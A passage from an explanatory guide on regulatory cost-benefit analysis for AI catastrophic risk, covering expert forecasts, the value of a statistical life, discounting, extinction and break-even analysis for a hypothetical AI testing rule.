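A 10 percent chance over five years is 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1 percent a year. Dividing 10 by 5 gives 2 percent, which is close enough for most purposes, but the error grows as the probability rises. A 50 percent chance over five years is 12.9 percent a year, while dividing by 5 gives 10 percent.

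The assumption of constant risk matters more than the arithmetic. If the yearly risk roughly doubled each year and still added up to 10 percent over five years, it would be about 0.3 percent in the first year and 5.3 percent in the fifth. An agency that used the constant rate for a rule taking effect in the fifth year would then understate that year's risk by more than half. When an agency expects the technology to change quickly, it should ask experts for a separate estimate for each year, or at least for two periods.

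### Why an extinction forecast does not give a benefit

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The AI specialists' median was 12 percent, and the superforecasters' about 2 percent, for the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

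The groups had four months to persuade each other and a reward for good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to check the answer for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

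Even if everyone had agreed on 3 percent, an agency could use the figure as at most a rough baseline probability for the testing rule. The agency would still need another source for the rule's effect size.

| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Estimate | Yearly equivalent | Use in an impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic study, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 1.25% in 2028, or 0.4% with safeguards | The same | Effect size of a package of safeguards, if AI gains the ability |
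| Delphi study, 2026 | One category of AI harm becomes catastrophic | 10% or more over five years for 18 of 24 risks | About 2.1% or more | Ranking of risks |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 3% (specialists) or 0.38% (superforecasters) by 2100 | About 0.04% or 0.005% | Possible baseline, with no effect size |

### Forecasters underestimated AI and overestimated what it did in the laboratory

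Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions and finds that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

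Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual one, but no more accurate than extending the trend. An agency forecasting AI abilities for its baseline should therefore start by extending the trend, and replace the result with an expert's opinion only if it has a good reason.

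The epidemic study had the same problem almost immediately. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the participants' own reasoning, the risk for 2028 should then have been about 1.5 percent, five times their unconditional estimate.

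But a high test score may not translate into practical help. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use the language models available in mid-2025. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete three core tasks:

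| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the least accurate forecasts, although the samples of forecasters were small. The trial was also small, with about five people succeeding in one group and about four in the other, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI. Newer models may help more.

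Seeing the results barely changed the forecasters' estimates. They put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage at 0.3 percent beforehand and 0.2 percent afterwards. The question counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Experts in the earlier study had put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI passed the troubleshooting test. AI had passed it by the time of the new survey, yet the forecasters' initial estimate was far lower. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the gap does not prove that the earlier experts were wrong. But an agency should repeat a conditional question once the condition has come true, because people's answers may change when it is no longer hypothetical.

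Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates that depended on the results of future trials. If a quarter of the novices with language models completed the tasks, and 5 percent of those without did, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent. If half of the novices with language models succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 percent. An agency could use these estimates to update its baseline whenever someone runs a new trial.

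### Why a good record says little about rare events

The tournament results give no support for favoring the long-term forecasts of participants who were most accurate in the short term. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophe than the rest.

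Long-range forecasts sometimes have value. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders by 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, since borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and have a long history to study. AI changes faster and has a shorter history.

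It also takes too long to find out which experts are right about rare events. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.3 percent and another at 1.5 percent. A year without an epidemic is only slightly more likely if the first expert is right, so it would take about 250 such years before the record favored the first expert by 20 to 1. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concluded that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Even so, the economic analysis *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes its probabilities of biological catastrophe from the 2022 tournament and treats them as the gold standard. They may well be the best figures available, but an agency that uses them should not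 present the forecasters' record on short-term questions as proof of accuracy on catastrophes.

### How wording, selection and averaging move the answer

The format of a question can greatly change the answer. In one survey of the American public, about 66 percent said that AI was "not at all likely" to cause human extinction. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a median of 15 percent and a mean of 26 percent when the same researchers later asked for a percentage chance by 2100. People who have no number in mind may pick a round one that feels small. The Forecasting Research Institute also found a surprisingly large difference in a public survey between answers given as percentages and answers given as odds, such as 1 in 10,000.

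Question wording affects specialists' answers too. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10 percent when the question asked whether this would happen because humans failed to control AI, which is only one way it could happen. Different people answered the two questions, and because 5 and 10 percent are both popular round numbers, a small difference between the groups could have moved the median from one to the other. Whatever the reason for the gap, an agency could double its benefit estimate by choosing one wording over the other.

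Selection bias is harder to correct. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its next survey, and most did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in the threat. If others declined for the same reason, the survey overstated concern in the field. The Delphi study has a similar weakness. Some participants nominated themselves, and only 20 percent of the 826 people whom Saeri and colleagues could track completed the survey. An agency can reduce the problem by drawing names at random from a published list and questioning a sample of those who decline.

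Even with a representative panel, the agency still has to combine very different answers. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more. For a $1 trillion loss, a rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $5 million a year at the lower figure and $1 billion at the higher one. The range was much narrower in the follow-up survey, after respondents had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something or simply moved toward the group.

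The choice of average matters most when a few people give very high answers. If 45 experts say 0.3 percent and one says 50 percent, the median is 0.3 percent but the mean is 1.4 percent. The expected loss from a $1 trillion event is $3 billion a year using the median and about $14 billion a year using the mean. An agency that considers each expert equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected loss has to account for the chance that the worried expert is correct. But a single careless answer could more than quadruple the estimated benefit, so the agency should publish both figures and ask the expert who said 50 percent to explain the estimate.

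## Putting a money value on mass deaths and economy-wide losses

An agency that has estimated the probability of a catastrophe must also estimate the loss, so that it can multiply the two. For a disaster that kills a million Americans, the deaths account for most of the loss. Analysts value them using what people pay to avoid small everyday risks. This method gives defensible results for a disaster that is unlikely in any one year, but not for the certain death of a whole population.

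### How economists estimate the VSL

Most US estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,400 more. Workers who take the riskier job accept $1,400 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $14 million. The method assumes that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. European agencies rely more on surveys that ask people what they would pay for a small gain in safety, as Shulman and Thornley note. But respondents don't actually pay, and many find a 1-in-100,000 risk hard to picture. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, which draws on studies from 2009 to 2023, reports no significant difference between results from surveys and those from observed behavior.

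The 2003 Circular A-4 does not prescribe a VSL. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the circular cites studies with values from $1 million to $10 million and leaves the choice to agencies, which have since moved above that range. The Department of Transportation updates its VSL for prices and incomes, and its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives almost the same figure for the Department of Health and Human Services. The UK's Department for Transport uses a little over £2 million, and a 2019 European Commission handbook on transport costs used €3.6 million.

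| Source | Value per death avoided | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| DOT | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| HHS, for deaths avoided in 2026 | $14.1 million (range $6.6 million to $21.5 million) | 2025 |
| OECD, for the United States | $8.5 million | 2022 |
| OECD, for the EU | $8.4 million | 2022 |
| OECD, for the world | $2.7 million | 2022 |
| European Commission transport handbook | €3.6 million | 2016 |
| UK Department for Transport | A little over £2 million | Recent years |

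Part of the variation comes from income, because richer people can pay more for safety. The OECD recommends scaling the VSL in proportion to a country's output per person. But income does not explain why DOT's value for the United States in 2022 was $12.5 million while the OECD recommends $8.5 million for that year. The two organizations chose different studies and combined them differently.

The victims' ages could also change the result. HHS divides its VSL by the discounted years that an average 40-year-old has left, which gives $611,000 per year of life at a 3 percent discount rate. If a pandemic mostly killed people with ten discounted years left, a million deaths would be valued at $6.1 trillion by this method and $14.1 trillion at the full VSL. Circular A-4 says the VSL should not vary by age, but it suggests that agencies consider showing both calculations.

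### What the EPA stopped doing in January 2026

The EPA has partly stopped putting a money value on lives saved. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) traces the agency's decision to stop monetizing some health benefits to an analysis released on January 12 with a rule on combustion turbines, which generate electricity from gas. An internal email extended the policy to every proposal from the agency's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

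The change covers only fine particles and ozone (the main ingredient of smog), and the EPA has not abandoned the VSL. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page last updated two weeks after the announcement, still recommends a VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Shulman and Thornley adjust this for inflation and income growth to get about $12.2 million for 2021. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers effects on health. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that the EPA has said it will resume monetizing them once its models meet "rigorous" standards. Until then, it will report only the change in emissions. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* objects that one can learn almost nothing about health from emissions alone, because the effect depends on who breathes the pollution.

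Still, those two pollutants have accounted for most of the monetized benefits of all federal rules in recent decades, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future. The EPA objected to its own earlier use of single "point estimates". The institute replies that the agency had published ranges alongside them for decades. The institute adds that the turbine analysis devotes only six lines to uncertainty about costs, which the agency still states in dollars. This is a strong objection, because if costs and benefits are both uncertain, uncertainty is no reason to leave out only the benefits.

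The EPA's argument would be harder to answer for an AI rule, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. An agency that applied the EPA's standard consistently would not put a money value on preventing one.

### An $18 trillion catastrophe

Suppose an AI catastrophe kills one million people in the United States and causes $5 trillion in lost output. At an assumed VSL of $13 million, slightly below the current DOT and HHS values, the total is:

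**(1,000,000 × $13 million) + $5 trillion = $18 trillion**

The total would be $11.6 trillion with the low HHS value and $26.5 trillion with the high one. It would be $7.7 trillion if the million victims were spread around the world and an agency used the OECD's global VSL.

The death toll has a precedent in COVID-19, which killed more than 1.2 million Americans. At the same VSL, the loss from those deaths would be about $16 trillion.

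For the testing rule, the agency can multiply the $18 trillion by the probability and effect size from the earlier example. If the yearly probability is 0.1 percent and the rule removes 18 percent of the risk, the benefit is about $3.2 billion a year, compared with a cost of $500 million.

### Why the VSL cannot price the whole population

The United States has about 340 million people. At $13 million each, their deaths would be a loss of $4,420 trillion. American households hold roughly $180 trillion in total wealth, so the country could not pay even a twentieth of the $4,420 trillion to save everyone.

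The calculation goes wrong because the VSL measures what people will pay for a *small* cut in risk. Someone might pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, but few people could pay $130,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance. As people give up more money, each remaining dollar becomes more valuable, so the amount they will pay grows more slowly than the risk they avoid.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes assumptions that show how quickly this happens. He values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's spending, or about $10 million, and assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the money. If people had to pay out of a single year's spending, they would give up a share *s* to remove a risk of death *p*, where:

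***s* / (1 − *s*) = 180 × *p***

| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk | Most a person would pay from $56,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $36,000 |
| Certain death | $10 million | $55,700 |

People could pay more if they spread the cost over several years, but never more than they own and can borrow. The VSL works well in the first row of the table, tolerably in the second, and badly in the rest. The EPA notes that its rules typically cut risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year.

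The $18 trillion figure is still usable because the agency multiplies it by a small probability. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of an event that kills one American in 340 gives each person about a 3-in-a-million risk of dying. At a VSL of $13 million, removing that risk is worth $38 per person, or about $13 billion for the whole country, which equals 0.1 percent of $13 trillion. An agency should therefore present the $18 trillion as an input to an expected loss, not as the amount Americans would pay to stop a catastrophe that was certain to happen.

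The choice of VSL also matters for worldwide estimates. Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, estimates that "normal" AI risks, meaning those short of extinction, have a probability of 0.002 to 0.006 percent and could cost $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion by the end of the century. Those totals match a VSL of $9 million applied to 8 billion people and multiplied by those probabilities. They would be 70 percent lower with the OECD's global VSL. Herzog does not apply the same trade-off to existential risks and favors banning the applications that pose them.

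A million people dying together may also be worse than a million separate deaths. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher VSL for deaths from nuclear winter or engineered pandemics, since the EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended one for cancer. The OECD advises against adjusting the VSL for the type of risk. It found that cancer had a significant effect on the VSL but considers a standard premium hard to apply because cancers and circumstances vary so much. An agency could use the standard value in its main estimate and show a higher one separately.

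### Lost output and double counting

The $5 trillion in lost output is about 16 percent of a year's US output. A fall of 4 percent that lasted four years would cost about that much. Comparable estimates range widely:

- The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in October 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, of which $7.6 trillion was lost output and the rest was deaths and illness.
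- In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London modeled a cyberattack on a major payments system. The world lost $3.5 trillion in output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. In the most severe version, the world lost $16 trillion.
- In 2015, Lloyd's modeled an attack on the power grid of the northeastern United States, with losses of $243 billion to $1 trillion.

The assumed $5 trillion is therefore plausible for a pandemic but high for a cyberattack. A cyberattack would probably also kill far fewer than a million people, so an agency should make a separate estimate for each kind of event.

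If analysts know only the direct damage, they can apply a *disaster multiplier* to account for indirect losses, such as those from factories that close because their suppliers have closed. Stéphane Hallegatte's 2008 model of Hurricane Katrina put direct losses in Louisiana at $107 billion and total losses at $149 billion, a multiplier of 1.4. The multiplier in the model reached 2 when direct losses exceeded $200 billion, because the region ran short of the capacity to rebuild. Louisiana could get help from the other 49 states, so a national disaster could have a larger multiplier. The $5 trillion already covers the whole economy, so applying a multiplier to it would count indirect losses twice.

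Adding lost output to the VSL can count some losses twice. People pay to stay alive partly because they expect to earn and spend money, so the VSL already includes much of what the victims would have earned. Suppose 600,000 of the million victims would each have produced $150,000 a year for 20 years, a total of $1.8 trillion before discounting. If the $5 trillion includes this amount, and the workers would have spent all of it on themselves, the agency should subtract it, leaving a total loss of $16.2 trillion. Any part that would have gone to other people, such as taxes for public services, still counts. So do medical costs, which the OECD recommends adding to the VSL.

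An agency can make a similar error with property. A factory is worth roughly the profits it will earn, so counting both the value of a destroyed factory and all its lost profits counts the same loss twice.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the average

The $18 trillion figure is for one event, but a catastrophe could be far larger. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that very unlikely outcomes can make the expected loss infinite, a result that became known as the *dismal theorem*.

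Weitzman assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. He also assumed that the probability of extreme losses falls slowly as the losses grow, which statisticians call a *fat tail*. He argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when analysts have too little data to know how variable the world is.

An example with invented probabilities shows how the two assumptions interact. As before, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the money:

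| Income falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Fat tail: probability | Value × probability | Thin tail: probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.04 |
| One-quarter | 16 | 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.016 |
| One-eighth | 64 | 0.25% | 0.16 | 0.01% | 0.0064 |

With the fat tail, each row adds twice as much as the row above, so the sum grows without limit. Society should then give up almost any amount today to guarantee itself one more dollar in the worst outcomes. With the thin tail, each row adds less than the row above, and the sum never exceeds 0.07.

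Critics have mostly challenged the theorem's assumptions. William Nordhaus argued that it holds only under special conditions, and that the same logic would imply unlimited spending on every hazard with a tiny chance of ruin, such as asteroids. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the infinity disappears if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, and that a thin-tailed risk can then justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange added that no real policy guarantees a dollar in every possible disaster, so the theorem does not make any particular policy infinitely valuable. Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a limit based on the value of human survival, but acknowledged that the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

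The critics are right that an agency cannot use an infinite benefit, and extinction limits how many living people can die. But Weitzman identified a real problem, which is that a finite estimate can depend heavily on the largest loss included. In the fat-tailed example, the sum is 0.28 after three rows and 1.24 after five. An agency should therefore state the largest loss it included and show how the result changes with a different cutoff.

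### Several catastrophes at once

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a country cannot always judge catastrophes one at a time. In their model, independent catastrophes strike at random, and each one permanently reduces everyone's consumption. A government can eliminate any of them by giving up a fixed share of consumption forever.

Suppose a pandemic risk and an AI risk are the same size, people would give up 20 percent of consumption to eliminate either one alone, and eliminating each costs 18 percent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but under the assumption used above about the value of an extra dollar, eliminating both is worth only 33.3 percent, not 40. Once the government has eliminated one risk, eliminating the other is worth 16.7 percent, which is less than its 18 percent cost, so the best choice is to eliminate only one. The second project is worth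 less because people who have escaped the first disaster expect to be richer, so an extra dollar is worth less to them.

This effect is large only for projects that cost a substantial share of national income. The testing rule's $500 million is less than 0.002 percent of US output, so an agency can assess it separately. The effect matters more for proposals to spend one percent or more of output on AI risk, which would compete with equally expensive proposals to address pandemics and nuclear war.

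Martin and Pindyck later added deaths to the model, using the VSL to convert them into an equivalent loss of consumption. They estimated that people would give up 10 percent or more of consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because pandemics also shrink the economy.

### The case from standard cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley use ordinary US cost-benefit methods to argue that the government spends far too little on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If the risks are independent and constant, the combined chance is about 1.85 percent per decade.

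They then consider a package of measures, including vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The cautious version of their calculation has four steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
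2. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
3. At a VSL of $7 million, the lowest in DOT's range at the time, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, its present value at a 7 percent discount rate is $646 billion, more than the $400 billion cost.

The benefit is over 20 times the cost under the assumptions they find more reasonable: a cut of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate. They use the VSL within its normal range, since a cut of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is a cut of about 1 in 18,000 a year.

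The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They describe this as an illustration, not a full defense. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the cautious version would fail. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley don't calculate how much of the benefit comes from that part. An agency can cite their work as evidence that catastrophic risks deserve more money, but it still needs its own estimate of how much the testing rule would reduce risk.

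The argument is stronger for pandemics like COVID-19, because they have happened about once a century and nobody has to forecast something unprecedented. If one costs $16 trillion, lowering its yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year.

### Charles Jones on growth and AI safety spending

Jones (2023) asked in *The AI Dilemma* how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives an example in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of killing everyone. After 40 years, people would be 45 times richer if they survived, but there would be a one-in-three chance that AI had killed everyone by then.

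Whether they should take the gamble depends on how much their well-being improves as they get richer. If every 10 percent rise in income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are, the gamble is worth taking. If well-being approaches a ceiling as income rises, even small risks look bad. If AI also cures diseases, people would be trading one risk of death for another, and Jones found that fairly large risks can then be worth taking.

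In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The baseline has these assumptions:

- There is a single 1 percent chance of extinction, which comes after ten years.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending equal to one full year of output would eliminate half of the avoidable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

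Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the best spending level falls to 8.3 percent of output. If spending a year's output would eliminate only a fifth of the avoidable risk, it falls to 7.2 percent. Over 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 percent of output, but in a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

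However, the baseline result fails a simple check. Annual output is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million, so the program costs four times its benefit. The error appears to be one of units, because Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but seems to count only one year of spending in a ten-year program. In his formula, spending is worthwhile only if a certain product exceeds 1. That product is 3 in his baseline, but counting all ten years of spending lowers it to 0.3, and the best policy would then be to spend nothing.

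These numbers come from a March 2025 draft, so an agency should check the calculation in later versions before citing the percentages. Jones's simpler point still holds, because removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person at that VSL. Large spending could still be justified if the risk were 10 percent, or if the first few billion dollars were unusually effective, which is plausible for a field that has received little money. Nobody has measured that effectiveness, and the result depends on it as much as on the risk.

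Platypus Economics discloses that Jones is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, and that he wrote both papers before the move. An agency that relies on the papers should repeat the disclosure, since Anthropic would be subject to rules like the one in the example.

Later models have the same gap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research could lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or, with a lower starting probability, from 25 to 14 percent. Gan says these results come from judgments about risk, not estimated probabilities. An agency can use such a model to see which assumptions matter, but not to obtain an effect size.

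### Discounting a distant catastrophe

If the $18 trillion loss happens in 50 years, its value today depends mostly on the discount rate, and official rates vary between governments. The last column of the table follows the OECD's advice to let the VSL grow with income before discounting. It uses the HHS growth rate of 1.117 percent a year for the VSL and keeps lost output at $5 trillion:

| Discount rate | Present value of $18 trillion | Present value with a growing VSL |
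|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6.7 trillion | $10.3 trillion |
| 3% | $4.1 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| 7% | $0.6 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

With a constant value of a statistical life, a million deaths 50 years from now count the same as about 34,000 deaths today at a 7 percent discount rate, or about 372,000 at 2 percent. Many people find it wrong to value a death less because it happens later. Economists usually answer that they are discounting money, since a dollar invested now could pay for more safety later. That argument is weaker for a catastrophe that would also destroy the investments.

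The discount rate matters much less if the loss would come soon. A loss of $18 trillion in five years is worth $16.3 trillion today at 2 percent and $12.8 trillion at 7 percent. Disagreement about when an AI catastrophe might happen can therefore change the result more than disagreement about the rate.

### Future generations and extinction

An estimate based on the VSL covers only people who are alive when the catastrophe happens, so an event that kills everyone counts as only slightly worse than one that kills 99 percent of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it would be far worse, because it would also prevent all future lives. Others hold that nobody is harmed by never existing. Data can't settle this disagreement, so an agency has to choose a position and disclose it.

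The choice of discount rate can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose each future generation counts as much as the present one before discounting, and generations are 30 years apart. At a 3 percent discount rate, all future generations together add 70 percent to the loss from extinction. At 1 percent, they add almost 290 percent. At zero, the loss has no limit unless the analyst assumes that humanity would eventually have ended anyway. An analyst who picks a discount rate for a long-term forecast therefore also decides how much future people count, perhaps without intending to.

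Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to base policy on the view that losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. That view would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. They calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years their package would save belong to people already alive, so a cautious estimate of the benefit is still about $517 billion when counting only those people.

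For the testing rule, the main estimate could cover people living in the United States, as the 2003 circular requires, with future generations in a separate line. The agency should say whether it counted people not yet born, because readers could otherwise mistake their omission for a finding that their lives are worth nothing. It should also say what weight it gave them and whether it placed a value on any loss from extinction beyond the deaths it would cause.

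## Break-even analysis when the probability cannot be estimated

An agency that cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe can use break-even analysis, which calculates how much the rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. If the testing rule costs $500 million a year and the catastrophe would cost $18 trillion, the rule has to lower the yearly probability by about 1 in 36,000 to break even. The agency then has to judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible, which is easier than estimating the probability but still requires evidence.

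### The calculation and its official standing

For a single type of event, a rule breaks even when:

**cost = baseline probability × share of the risk removed × loss**

An analyst who knows three of these quantities can solve for the fourth. With a baseline of 0.1 percent a year and a loss of $18 trillion, the testing rule must remove at least 2.8 percent of the risk to break even. If it removes 18 percent of the risk, as in the earlier example, the loss must be at least $2.8 trillion, the value of about 214,000 deaths at a VSL of $13 million.

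The 2003 Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis, which it calls "threshold" analysis, whenever unquantified effects are likely to be important. The analyst calculates how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. The 2023 version kept the method and applied it to catastrophic events, where an agency may know roughly what the event would cost but not how much a rule would lower its probability. British officials use the same method under the Green Book, which calls the result a "switching value".

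The agency should first subtract any benefits it can express in dollars from the rule's cost. If the testing rule prevented $100 million of fraud a year, avoided catastrophes would have to cover only the remaining $400 million, and the required reduction would fall to 1 in 45,000.

A break-even result does not show that benefits justify costs. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, defends the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) but finds it most useful when the agency can put an upper or lower bound on the unknown quantity. Without a bound, the agency cannot tell whether the actual probability is above or below the break-even value.

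### One rule and two very different thresholds

The reduction of 1 in 36,000 is the baseline probability multiplied by the share of the risk that the rule removes. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk, the baseline must be at least 1 in 3,600 a year for the rule to break even. Over 30 years, that adds up to a chance of about 0.8 percent.

An event close to the minimum in California's SB 53 would involve 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The deaths are valued at $650 million, bringing the total loss to $1.65 billion. To cover its cost, the rule has to prevent about 0.3 of these events a year, or one every 3.3 years. If it prevents only a tenth of them, about three would have to happen each year without the rule for it to break even.

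The required baseline changes with both the loss and the share of the risk that the rule removes:

| Share of risk removed | $18 trillion loss | $1 trillion loss | $100 billion loss | $1.65 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 18,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.6 events a year |
| 10% | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 3 events a year |
| 1% | 1 in 360 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 30 events a year |

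The break-even threshold for an $18 trillion catastrophe is nearly 11,000 times lower than for a $1.65 billion event, which makes it easier to meet but much harder to check against the record. If the smaller events happened three times a year on average, there would be only a 5 percent chance of a year without one. Developers' incident reports have so far disclosed no event of that size, so an agency would struggle to justify the rule by such events alone. But decades without an $18 trillion catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly probability of 1 in 3,600.

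### Homeland security rules after September 11

The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for many of its rules, because it can estimate the damage from a terrorist attack but rarely the chance that a rule will prevent one. In its 2007 proposal for REAL ID, which set security standards for driver's licenses, the department considered an attack on the scale of September 11. If it counted only the immediate losses, about $64 billion, the rule had to lower the yearly probability of such an attack by 3.6 percentage points to break even. If it also counted longer-run losses, about $375 billion in total, the required reduction fell to 0.6 points. The sixfold difference came entirely from the choice of which losses to count.

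In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008), Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of RAND analyzed a rule requiring travelers to show passports or similar documents at US land borders. They used an insurance industry model to estimate expected terrorism losses in the United States at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would break even if it prevented between 7 and 13 percent of those losses. If the true risk were half as large, the required share would double.

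A border official can more easily discuss whether document checks might prevent a tenth of terrorism losses than whether they would lower the probability of one particular attack by 0.6 points. But Willis and LaTourrette could ask the easier question only because the insurance model supplied a baseline, and the model's estimate of how often terrorists would attack was uncertain.

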